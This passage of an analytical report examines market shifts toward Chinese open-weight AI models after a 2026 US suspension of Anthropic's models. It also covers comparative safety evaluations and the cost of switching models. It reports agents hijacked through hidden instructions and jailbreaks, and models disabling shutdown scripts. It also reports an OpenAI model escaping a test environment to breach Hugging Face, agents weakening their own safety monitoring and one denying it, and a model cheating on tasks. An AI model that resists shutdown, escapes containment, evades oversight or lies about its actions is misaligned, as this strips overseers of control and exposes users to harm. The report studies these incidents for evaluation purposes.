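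Anthropic's share of tokens on OpenRouter probably fell much further after its models became available again than it had while they were unavailable. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) had no Claude model in the top ten in mid-September. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 was eighth in the week to 11 October. In early December the model was fourth with 9.8 trillion tokens, more than all of Anthropic's models together had handled in any week of June, but this was only about 4 per cent of a much larger total.

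Most of the growth went to cheap Chinese models. OpenRouter's weekly totals for the leading models, as Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Chu's article and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) report them, were:

| Week in 2026 | All models | Leading Chinese models | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 trillion | 61.2 trillion | 21.8 trillion |
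| 5–11 October | 172 trillion | 86.7 trillion | 19.0 trillion |
| 16–22 November | 210 trillion | 111.2 trillion | 19.2 trillion |

The national figures for November cover only the nine most used models, so an American model that falls to tenth place is no longer counted. As of the November count, Chinese models had led for thirty weeks in a row, so the run began around the start of May, about six weeks before the suspension.

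The rise in Chinese models' share began earlier. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts Chinese open-weight models at less than 2 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024 and at about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. In late November 2025, only one Chinese model was in the top nine. By April 2026, Chinese developers had more than half of the traffic in Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), which analyses the platform's largest vendors, and Anthropic's share had fallen from about 25 per cent to about 12 per cent within a year. Codesota's shares are not directly comparable with those in the June analysis, which uses a different base, but in both, most of the change came before the US government had restricted any model.

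Older restrictions could still have contributed, because some developers in places that American companies refuse to serve may use OpenRouter. The published totals do not separate these developers from other users.

### Tokens and money

This shift was smaller in spending than in tokens. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models, most of the popular ones Chinese, rose from 31 per cent of tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 78 per cent in late November 2026. Closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the spending, which implies that their tokens cost roughly ten times as much on average as those from open-weight models.

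AI agents account for much of the difference. An agent may call a model dozens of times for one task, resending the earlier instructions, files and results each time. In October the average agentic request on OpenRouter had 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a human one. Agents' share of tokens grew from 19 to 79 per cent over the year. A developer who uses an expensive model to plan a job and a cheap one for the repetitive reading will therefore add far more tokens to the cheap model's total. Giveaways also inflated the counts. Dataconomy describes free promotions of MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, in coding tools.

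EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Google, also an American company, took its first lead of 2026 over Anthropic in spending on OpenRouter on 30 November. Until then, for five months after the suspension, customers there still spent more on Anthropic's models than on Google's.

Chinese models matter much less in surveys of large companies. Menlo Ventures, an American venture capital firm, surveyed companies in late 2025 and found that Anthropic received about 40 per cent of their spending on language model APIs, while Chinese open-weight models had around 1 per cent of usage. The survey predates the suspension, and Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it had an interest in the result. Its next report, *2026* (2026), puts enterprise spending on AI at $177 billion, more than four times the figure of a year earlier.

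OpenRouter handled 3.13 quadrillion tokens in the year to November. At $1 per million, the average price agents paid in early January before prices fell, those tokens would have cost $3.1 billion. That is less than 2 per cent of Menlo's figure, although Menlo probably counts many things besides tokens.

These sources need not conflict, since a bank may pay Anthropic through its cloud provider while thousands of small developers run Chinese models through OpenRouter. Companies that run open-weight models on their own machines don't pay the developer, so spending surveys understate the use of these models, and OpenRouter's data leaves out this use entirely. We therefore can't tell from either source which country's models are used more worldwide.

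### Does restriction drive users away?

Graylin, a digital fellow at Stanford, and Rosenwasser, a former US intelligence budget official, think the June order did damage that may not show up in market shares. They argue that foreign governments and companies will treat dependence on American AI as a risk in itself now that Washington has shown a model can disappear overnight. Those governments and companies will look for alternatives, and the easiest to get are Chinese and open. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the loss of trust to outlast the order.

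*Model Panic*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes much the same case. It argues that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi will use whatever is available and won't commit to technology that an official can turn off. It also doubts that restrictions contain dangerous abilities. After Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April, two security firms got comparable results by running several older open models in parallel on the same code. On this view, the restriction loses customers for the United States and adds little security.

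Graylin and Rosenwasser cite several announcements made within days of the order as evidence of the reaction. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as free of borders, and the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese developer, promoted its own system as avoiding "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was coincidence. But a model like GLM-5.2 takes months to build, so the order can at most have affected its release date and advertising. The announcements are good evidence that sellers thought buyers were worried, but they don't show that many buyers acted on that worry. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which Graylin and Rosenwasser also mention, had both turned to Qwen in 2025.

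The usual reply is that Chinese models spread because they are cheap. *Quantitative Analysis* puts the price of GLM-5.2 at a tenth of Fable 5's. Price also explains why Chinese models were gaining before June and kept gaining after Anthropic's models returned, which fear of American export controls cannot easily explain.

In 2025, however, even drastic differences in cost did not fully shift demand, and the market share of open models stayed steady, according to Tunguz (2025), a venture capitalist who looked at OpenRouter's data that December. OpenRouter's report says use of open models rose sharply in 2026, when they became good enough to run agents. Developers had ignored some cheap models for a year and began to use them once they were good enough.

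The price advantage is also smaller per task than per token. In one comparison, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used 16,000. If a model costs a sixth as much per token but needs 2.6 times as many tokens, it costs a little under half as much per task. A company might give up even a good saving like that to avoid moving to an unfamiliar system.

Price and better quality therefore account for most of the measured change. Any effect of lost trust is harder to measure. If a ministry quietly dropped American suppliers from its next tender, the change would not appear in OpenRouter's figures for years, if ever. Eighteen days may also have been too short to alarm people who would react strongly to a second order.

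Anthropic may also have lost some trust through its own decisions. *Quantitative Analysis* tracked discussions on Reddit and on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Anger at the government peaked on 12 June and then faded. By 2 July criticism of Anthropic was stronger, largely because of the terms on which Fable 5 had returned, which some users called a bait and switch. People who post on these forums don't represent the company's customers well, but they complained more about usage limits and prices than about American law.

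A company that loses trust in a supplier may still keep using it. The advice that spread after the suspension was to keep a second model ready, and one analyst told Reuters to expect "partial routing, not overnight replacement". A company that follows this advice has to test its software with more than one model, which makes it easier to switch later. Restrictions could therefore make lock-in less likely, at least among companies that have the resources for the extra work. A small clinic with one part-time technician is more likely to choose a single system that it thinks nobody can take away.

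For now that system is probably a Chinese open-weight model, but Beijing could damage trust in its own suppliers by adopting its draft export controls. R Street expects restrictions to harm China in the same way they harm the United States. If the controls take effect, the clinic might have to wait for the next version of its model or do without it.

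## Are the accessible systems less safe?

People who cannot use the leading American services often turn to Chinese open-weight models, as do many who choose on price. The second premise of the argument is that these models are less safe than the ones they replace. US government testers found large weaknesses in DeepSeek's 2025 models, but their results for a leading Chinese model in July 2026 were mixed. Hardly anyone outside the companies has compared how often Chinese and American agents exceed their instructions or resist shutdown when nobody is attacking or misusing them.

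### Four properties that can diverge

A hospital's scheduling agent can be unsafe in several ways. If it cancels appointments without being asked, its alignment is poor. If it helps an employee write a fraudulent letter, its safeguards have failed. If a stranger hides an instruction in an email and the agent sends out patient records, an attacker has hijacked it. Dangerous capability determines how much harm these failures can do. For example, a model that cannot write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) needs no safeguard against writing one.

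Developers can change one of these properties without changing the others. A filter on a provider's server blocks dangerous requests but doesn't make the model better aligned. Extra training can make a model better at attacking software while its refusals stay much the same. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the performance gains to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

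Open-weight models are also harder to correct after release. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes weights can no longer monitor or ban users. Users can also remove the safeguards, on purpose or as a side effect of fine-tuning.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

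The most detailed public comparisons come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

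TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on local machines. The results therefore don't apply directly to DeepSeek's own service, which may have extra filters. One of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also has open weights. If it did about as well as the closed models, the weakness was particular to DeepSeek and not a result of openness. But NIST's summary gives only an average for the American group.

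CAISI's next two evaluations contain little evidence about safety. In December 2025 CAISI reported how capable Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was, how many people had downloaded it and how often its answers supported the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese but 7 per cent in English. Whether this counts as poor alignment depends on whose intentions matter, since a Chinese developer may want the model to repeat the official line and a user in Taipei may not.

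In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's model solved 32 per cent of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 71 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This lag makes the model less dangerous as well as less useful. The evaluation covered capability and cost but not safeguards or hijacking.

The evaluation of GLM-5.2 in July was much more informative, and its results were mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a simulated office in which an agent handled emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers hid attacks in this material to try to make the agent carry out four malicious tasks. For each model and situation, they picked the most effective of 31 publicly available attacks, and none of these hijacked GLM-5.2. They also searched automatically for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2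 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The tailored attacks covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so their results are weaker evidence than those from the public attacks.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even when the testers used a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that required developing an exploit over many steps. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

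GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than the DeepSeek models had ten months earlier, in 2025, although the comparison is inexact because CAISI used newer attacks and different American models. A company that assumed all Chinese models were as easy to hijack as R1-0528 would be relying on old evidence.

Later in July, the two governments' institutes tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only the model's ability to attack computers and whether its safeguards hindered it. The safeguards did not. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty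 for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be harder to attack.

| Model and date | Safeguards | Hijacking | Capability to attack software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528, September 2025 | Answered 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak (US models: 8%) | 12 times more likely than US models to follow an attacker | Well behind the best US model |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | No result | No result | 50.5% on CVE-Bench (GPT-5: 65.6%) |
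| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | No result | No result | 32% of hacking challenges (GPT-5.5: 71%) |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Refused most malicious cyber requests, but no exploit-development tasks | No public attack worked, and tailored attacks took longer than on other open models | 39% of hacking challenges (GPT-5.5: 71%) |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Did not prevent attempted attacks | No result | Step 17 of 32 in a simulated attack (top US models: 28.5) |

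The only evidence on alignment in these evaluations concerns political bias. It includes the figures for Kimi K2 Thinking and NIST's 2025 report that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. None of the five evaluations reported whether an agent exceeds its instructions or resists shutdown when nobody is trying to misuse or hijack it.

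Chinese open-weight models have since become better at attacking software. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)). The AI security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

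GLM-5.3's safeguards do not seem to have improved to match. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product and its staff chose the attacks, so somebody else should repeat the comparison. But the result is consistent with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to develop an exploit.

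### How far to trust the comparisons

CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) belongs to the Commerce Department, which also issued the order that led Anthropic to withdraw its models in June. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST lists several CAISI evaluations of Chinese models since the office took that name in June 2025, but no comparable report on an American one. Even if every test is fair, the public therefore hears about the faults of Chinese models more often than those of American ones.

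There are still good reasons to take the results seriously. CAISI published GLM-5.2's strong performance against hijacking, even though this did not support the case for avoiding Chinese models. It checked its set-up by reproducing some of the developers' scores, and it committed to a set of benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before it had the results. UK AISI, which does not answer to the US government, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

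The setup of CAISI's GLM-5.2 tests matters more than who employs the testers. In the safeguard and hijacking tests, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them, including any filters on the provider's servers. It ran the Chinese models without added filters, as a company would if it downloaded the weights and did nothing else. This is a fair comparison of what the two kinds of customer would use, but a poor comparison of the models themselves.

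*DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), by the Chinese safety group Concordia AI, reports that the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to it. Adding guardrails around the model improved its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the kind of harm. A clinic that runs the bare weights of a Chinese model probably has weaker safeguards than one that pays for an American service, but good guardrails may make the difference much smaller.

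### Few independent tests of alignment

In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. This is possible, but nobody has measured such a difference, so we can't use it to judge which models are better aligned. Ordinary evaluations may also miss faults in American models.

Concordia's study is the closest thing to an independent comparison of alignment from 2026. DeepSeek commissioned it but could not change the findings, and the two agreed on the fee in advance. Concordia compared the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek's previous version. DeepSeek's new model rewrote scripts meant to shut it down in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 per cent with them. Concordia's summary does not give these rates for the other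 models, so the 40 per cent does not show that American models are better aligned. The new model was safer than its predecessor overall, but more inclined than the other models to persuade people on harmful topics.

Fangcun AI, a safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University in Beijing, ran 34 tests of a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. According to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model disabled shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests after a warning that it was about to be turned off. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent. In another test, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that program alone.

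The drop from 39 to 2 per cent suggests that the model was mostly trying too hard to finish its task rather than pursuing survival as a goal in itself. Fangcun similarly wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". A clinic could reduce this problem with better instructions, but a 2 per cent failure rate would still be too high for an agent that runs thousands of jobs a day.

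Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, treats this as a separate problem from the model's ability to carry out attacks. The model could therefore cause trouble for a user even if no criminal was involved.

These tests may also not reflect how models behave in real use. Concordia often saw signs that DeepSeek's model had detected that it was being tested, especially in the shutdown tests, and warned readers to be careful with those results. A model might behave better when it detects a test, or it might treat the situation as a game and behave worse.

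There is good evidence that some widely used Chinese models have alignment problems. Except for political bias, though, there is little evidence that these problems are worse than those of American models. To find out whether they are worse, a neutral group would have to run the same tests on the leading models from both countries, with the same tools and instructions, and with and without filters.

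### When American agents misbehave

The break-in at Hugging Face last July shows that a closed American model can also be dangerous. The company investigated it with GLM-5.2. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the intruder was an experimental OpenAI model that had broken out of a cybersecurity test. The test environment, ExploitGym, was supposed to contain OpenAI's agents, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Safeguards against customer misuse would not have helped, because no customer was involved.

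Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) counted 19 published cases of misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents as of 16 October, most of them from May or June. One agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, much as Fangcun said of DeepSeek's model, but had no satisfying explanation.

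These 19 cases do not establish that OpenAI's agents are less safe than DeepSeek's, because nobody can calculate comparable incident rates without knowing how many jobs each company's agents carried out and how many incidents went unnoticed. OpenAI runs an enormous number of agents, monitors them and publishes some of what it finds. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers may have no monitoring, and the model's developer will not hear about an incident unless somebody reports it. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that outside researchers, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, have described agents escaping from test environments.

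American models are also open to hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. They found at least one successful attack on each of 13 leading models. But the models differed sharply in how many attacks worked, and more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the most robust models often worked on less robust ones too, while the reverse was rarely true. Since every model tested was hijacked at least once, a company choosing an agent should compare how often attacks on each one succeed.

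### Openness and nationality

Open weights can also make safety research easier. UK AISI says some research, including part of its own work on model transparency, requires access to the weights. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers without asking Z.ai for permission. Hanna Foerster, a computer science researcher at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, says that some closed providers give special access to people studying defence, but that academics studying attacks have much more trouble getting it.

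Openness is therefore a real advantage for finding faults, although a hosted provider has the advantage in correcting them.

Many comparisons confuse a model's openness with its nationality. In late 2025 the two were hard to separate, because most of the strongest open models were Chinese. Stanford HAI found that 22 releases from five Chinese developers ranked above the best open American model, gpt-oss-120b, on a leaderboard based on users' votes. The only other non-Chinese model in the top 25 was Mistral Large 3, from France.

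A year later users have more choice. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon released Ergo, also with open weights, on 1 December. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 per cent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 per cent for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5.

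These scores don't measure how easily somebody can hijack Ergo or remove its safeguards, and NIST's list includes no evaluation of either model. A firm that replaced GLM-5.2 with Ergo because of a ban on Chinese AI might avoid some risks associated with the Chinese government. But anybody with the weights could still remove Ergo's safeguards, and Ergo might be easier to hijack. A restriction on Chinese models could therefore also leave people with less safe systems.

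Chinese developers may become more selective about what they publish. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 DeepSeek set out a policy of testing each model without its guardrails before releasing the weights. If a model matches the leading closed systems in any of four risk areas (cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control), DeepSeek will release the weights only if its analysis shows a margin of safety. The policy relies on expert judgment instead of fixed limits, so it is hard to predict which models will pass. Users who depend on downloads might have to use older models, which would be less capable of serious harm but might lack the latest safety improvements.

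### When the safer model is also the more dangerous one

A company may restrict a model that has strong safeguards but is excellent at attacking software, while anyone can download another that is weaker in both respects. In July 2026, this was close to the situation with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was restricted, and GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. When CAISI tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent. CAISI switched off Mythos Preview's external filters for this test to see what the model could do.

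This rough calculation treats these scores as the chance that an attack succeeds. It assumes that criminals make 1,000 attempts with each model, and that the restricted model's safeguards block 95 per cent of attempts and the accessible model's block none.

The most severe exploits let an attacker run any code on the target. In the joint tests of Kimi K3, the strongest models produced such exploits in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 produced none. The last row of the table uses those rates:

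| Successful attacks in 1,000 attempts | Restricted model | Accessible model |
|---|---|---|
| All exploits, safeguards working | 29 | 214 |
| All exploits, after somebody steals the restricted weights | 572 | 214 |
| Most severe exploits, safeguards working | 24 | 0 |

Across all exploits, the restricted model is safer than the accessible one as long as its safeguards block more than about 63 per cent of attempts. If a thief removes the safeguards, the restricted model becomes much more dangerous. For the most severe exploits, it is more dangerous even with working safeguards, because a few attempts get through and the accessible model cannot produce such exploits.

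The zero in the table is uncertain. A model that failed all 41 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent. At that rate, 70 in 1,000 attacks would succeed and the ranking would reverse again.

The answer may also have changed since July. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests in September. By then Anthropic had a stronger model. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent, according to Z.ai's own figures, reported by eWeek. If an accessible model can produce severe exploits and has weak safeguards, keeping another model restricted no longer prevents most of the harm. UK AISI estimated in July that the best open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months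 through most of 2025.

The calculation also assumes that criminals try both models equally often, but a short list of approved customers would reduce attempts on the restricted model, and a low price could increase attempts on the accessible one. One long run of UK AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but the price of one Opus 4.6 run would pay for about 70 runs with it.

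A clinic choosing an agent to read patients' emails mainly needs a model that resists hijacking and does not exceed its instructions. The evidence on hijacking favours the closed American models, though by less than it did in 2025, and the evidence on alignment does not clearly favour either side. Greater capability could make an accident worse, since a weaker model might never have escaped OpenAI's test and reached Hugging Face. But most clinics would choose a general model such as Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards than Mythos.

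Approved users can also use a dangerous capability for defence. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If the software's makers fix them, the clinic benefits from a model it may never have access to.

Whether legal access affects these harms depends on who causes them. If a clinic cannot use a model that resists hijacking, its patients are at greater risk, and that risk could last as long as the clinic keeps the substitute. Access to a safer American model would protect the clinic's agent from hijacking, but criminals could still download the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and use it to attack the clinic.

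## What it costs to leave an AI system

A company may adopt a Chinese open-weight model because it is cheap, or because nothing better is legal where it operates, and later want something safer. The argument's third premise is that by then switching will cost more than the safer system is worth. Companies that have described a change of model in detail needed weeks or months, not decades. But they switched to save money, while a company that switches for safety may have to pay for the engineering and then pay more for the new model every year.

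### What carries over

Three companies that sell AI agents have published accounts of moving from Anthropic's Claude to Chinese models. A company that makes such a move has to deal with most of these parts of its toolchain:

| Part | What carries over | What the company must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The basic instructions | Wording that suited the old model |
| Tests | Test cases and records of past work | Checks for the new model's particular mistakes |
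| Tool interfaces | The tools themselves | Request formats, tool descriptions and usage limits |
| Fine-tuned parameters | The training examples, if anyone kept them | The parameters |
| Stored data and memory | Documents and records | Search indexes, in some cases |
| Serving hardware | The machines, if the new model fits | Software settings |
| Staff habits | Knowledge of the job | Knowledge of how the model tends to fail |

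Connecting a program to a new model is often easy. Many hosts of open-weight models copy the format of OpenAI's API, so a programmer may only need to change an address and a model name. Škvorc, in *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, recalls that this step was simple at Lindy, which sells an assistant for email and calendars, but that it was hard to prove users would still trust the assistant.

The copied formats also differ in small ways that are easy to miss. *What We Learned Moving Our Agent Loops from Anthropic to GLM* describes two mismatches that produced no error message at Unblocked, whose agents review code and answer questions about it. Its engineers sent GLM 5.2 a setting they thought meant minimal reasoning, but GLM treated every value except "high" as a request for the maximum. Unblocked paid for maximum reasoning on every call until somebody noticed. Because of the other mismatch,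 the company lost its discount on repeated text at two hosts.

A prompt is plain text, so it is easy to move to another model, but it may not work as well there. Firetiger's *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek without breaking everything* gives test scores for agents that investigate software failures. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 65 per cent as a drop-in replacement and 80 per cent with reasoning switched on, against 94 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The DeepSeek model had trouble finding the indirect effects of a change to a program, which Claude tended to consider without being told to. Firetiger then used an automated loop to rewrite the prompts and tool descriptions, adding, for example, an instruction to name everything that depends on a change but does not appear in it.

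Firetiger could measure the gap because it already had tests based on its agents' real work. A company without such tests has to build them before it can leave safely, but it can reuse them for the next move. Unblocked now compares every candidate the same way, with two models reviewing the same code and users reacting to the comments without knowing which model wrote them.

Tests can still miss what users care about. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did well on Lindy's stored tasks but failed almost immediately with a small group of real users, one of whom said it felt as if the assistant had had brain surgery overnight. Lindy also found that the same model could score differently depending on who hosted it. So when Lindy moved to DeepSeek V4 Flash, it raised the new model's share gradually and watched whether people kept using the product. It takes at least a few weeks to see whether they do.

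Fine-tuned parameters do not carry over to another model at all. A common method of fine-tuning leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small set of corrections, called an adapter. If *W* is one of the base model's tables of numbers, the adapter consists of two thin tables, *B* and *A*, and the company runs the model with *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter for it with 16 columns in *B* and 16 rows in *A* has about 131,000, less than 1 per cent as many, so it takes little computing power to train. But the adapter corrects one particular set of numbers. Another model's tables are usually different sizes, and even if the sizes match, the same correction would have a different and probably useless effect.

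A company can reuse its own training examples to train another model. But if it started from a model that other developers had already altered, recreating its system on a new base would also mean repeating their changes, and they may not have published their data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, found that 7 per cent of downloads went to models that developers had altered at least twice.

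An adapter for one generation of Qwen does not fit the next. A company must therefore retrain even when it upgrades within the same family, so switching to a rival at that point adds much less cost than switching at other times.

A company that changes AI systems can keep its documents and customer records, but it may have to rebuild the index used to search them. Many agents find documents with an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Lists from different embedding models are not comparable. The embedding model is often separate from the language model, so a company can often replace the language model and keep its index. If it replaces both, reprocessing the documents may be cheap. At 10 cents per million tokens, ten million passages of 300 tokens would cost $300. Resetting the thresholds for a good match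 and redoing the hand-checked examples takes more labour. The engineering blogger tian lists both among the things to rebuild. A script can move the notes that an agent keeps for itself to a new database, but it cannot ensure that the new model uses them in the same way.

Hardware matters only to companies that run models on their own machines. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 64 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone, and one with a trillion parameters at one byte each needs 1,000. A server bought for the smaller model cannot run the larger one. Unblocked and Lindy avoided this problem by renting. Switching to a closed hosted model requires no new hardware, but a hospital that chose open weights to keep patient records in the building would have to start sending those records to an outside provider, perhaps after a new legal review.

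People who switch also have to learn how the new model fails. On 11 August, Unblocked's code reviews on GLM failed more than 500 times in a day, and the team's first instinct was to move everything back to Claude. The failures came from problems at the companies hosting GLM. Unblocked had also set its limits on agent turns for a model that averaged 2.4 tool calls per answer. GLM explored more and made more mistakes, so those limits were no longer suitable.

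### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China included figures from larger companies in their November report. Three American companies gave the committees documents and briefings about their use of Chinese open-weight models.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The second is fine-tuned, so Airbnb would have to train a replacement to leave Qwen.

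The daily volumes are a poor guide to how hard it would be for Airbnb to replace Qwen. All 250,000 summaries are the same kind of job, so one replacement would cover them, and Airbnb could test it on as many real cases as it liked. Volume does make price important, because if a new model cost one cent more for each of the 330,000 daily exchanges and summaries, Airbnb would pay about $1.2 million more a year. The company also has experience with alternatives, since Qwen is one of 13 AI models there, according to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*.

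DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese AI models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could move most of its other uses off them almost immediately (Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026)).

This is an estimate, not a record of an actual move. A company under investigation has reason both to sound as if it could easily drop Chinese models and to warn Congress that a sudden ban would hurt. Still, the work of switching plausibly depends more on how much other software relies on a model than on how many models a company uses, so replacing one embedded model may take more work than replacing most of the others combined.

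In the hardest case, a large company needs six months to leave an AI system, which is short compared with removing Huawei's network equipment, the precedent the committees' chairmen cite. The chairmen have a stronger argument about the difficulty of tracing which models a product uses. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from Moonshot. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* notes that Anysphere disclosed this only after the release, and according to the House report it became public because an independent developer had identified the model. Until then, a customer who wanted to avoid Chinese models could not have known to leave Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an "AI bill of materials" among the chairmen's proposals.

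A customer who relies on a product like Cursor may also be able to switch models more easily than a customer who runs the weights directly. Anysphere could put a different base model under Composer and switch all its users at once, although it would have to repeat its own training first.

### What developers build on

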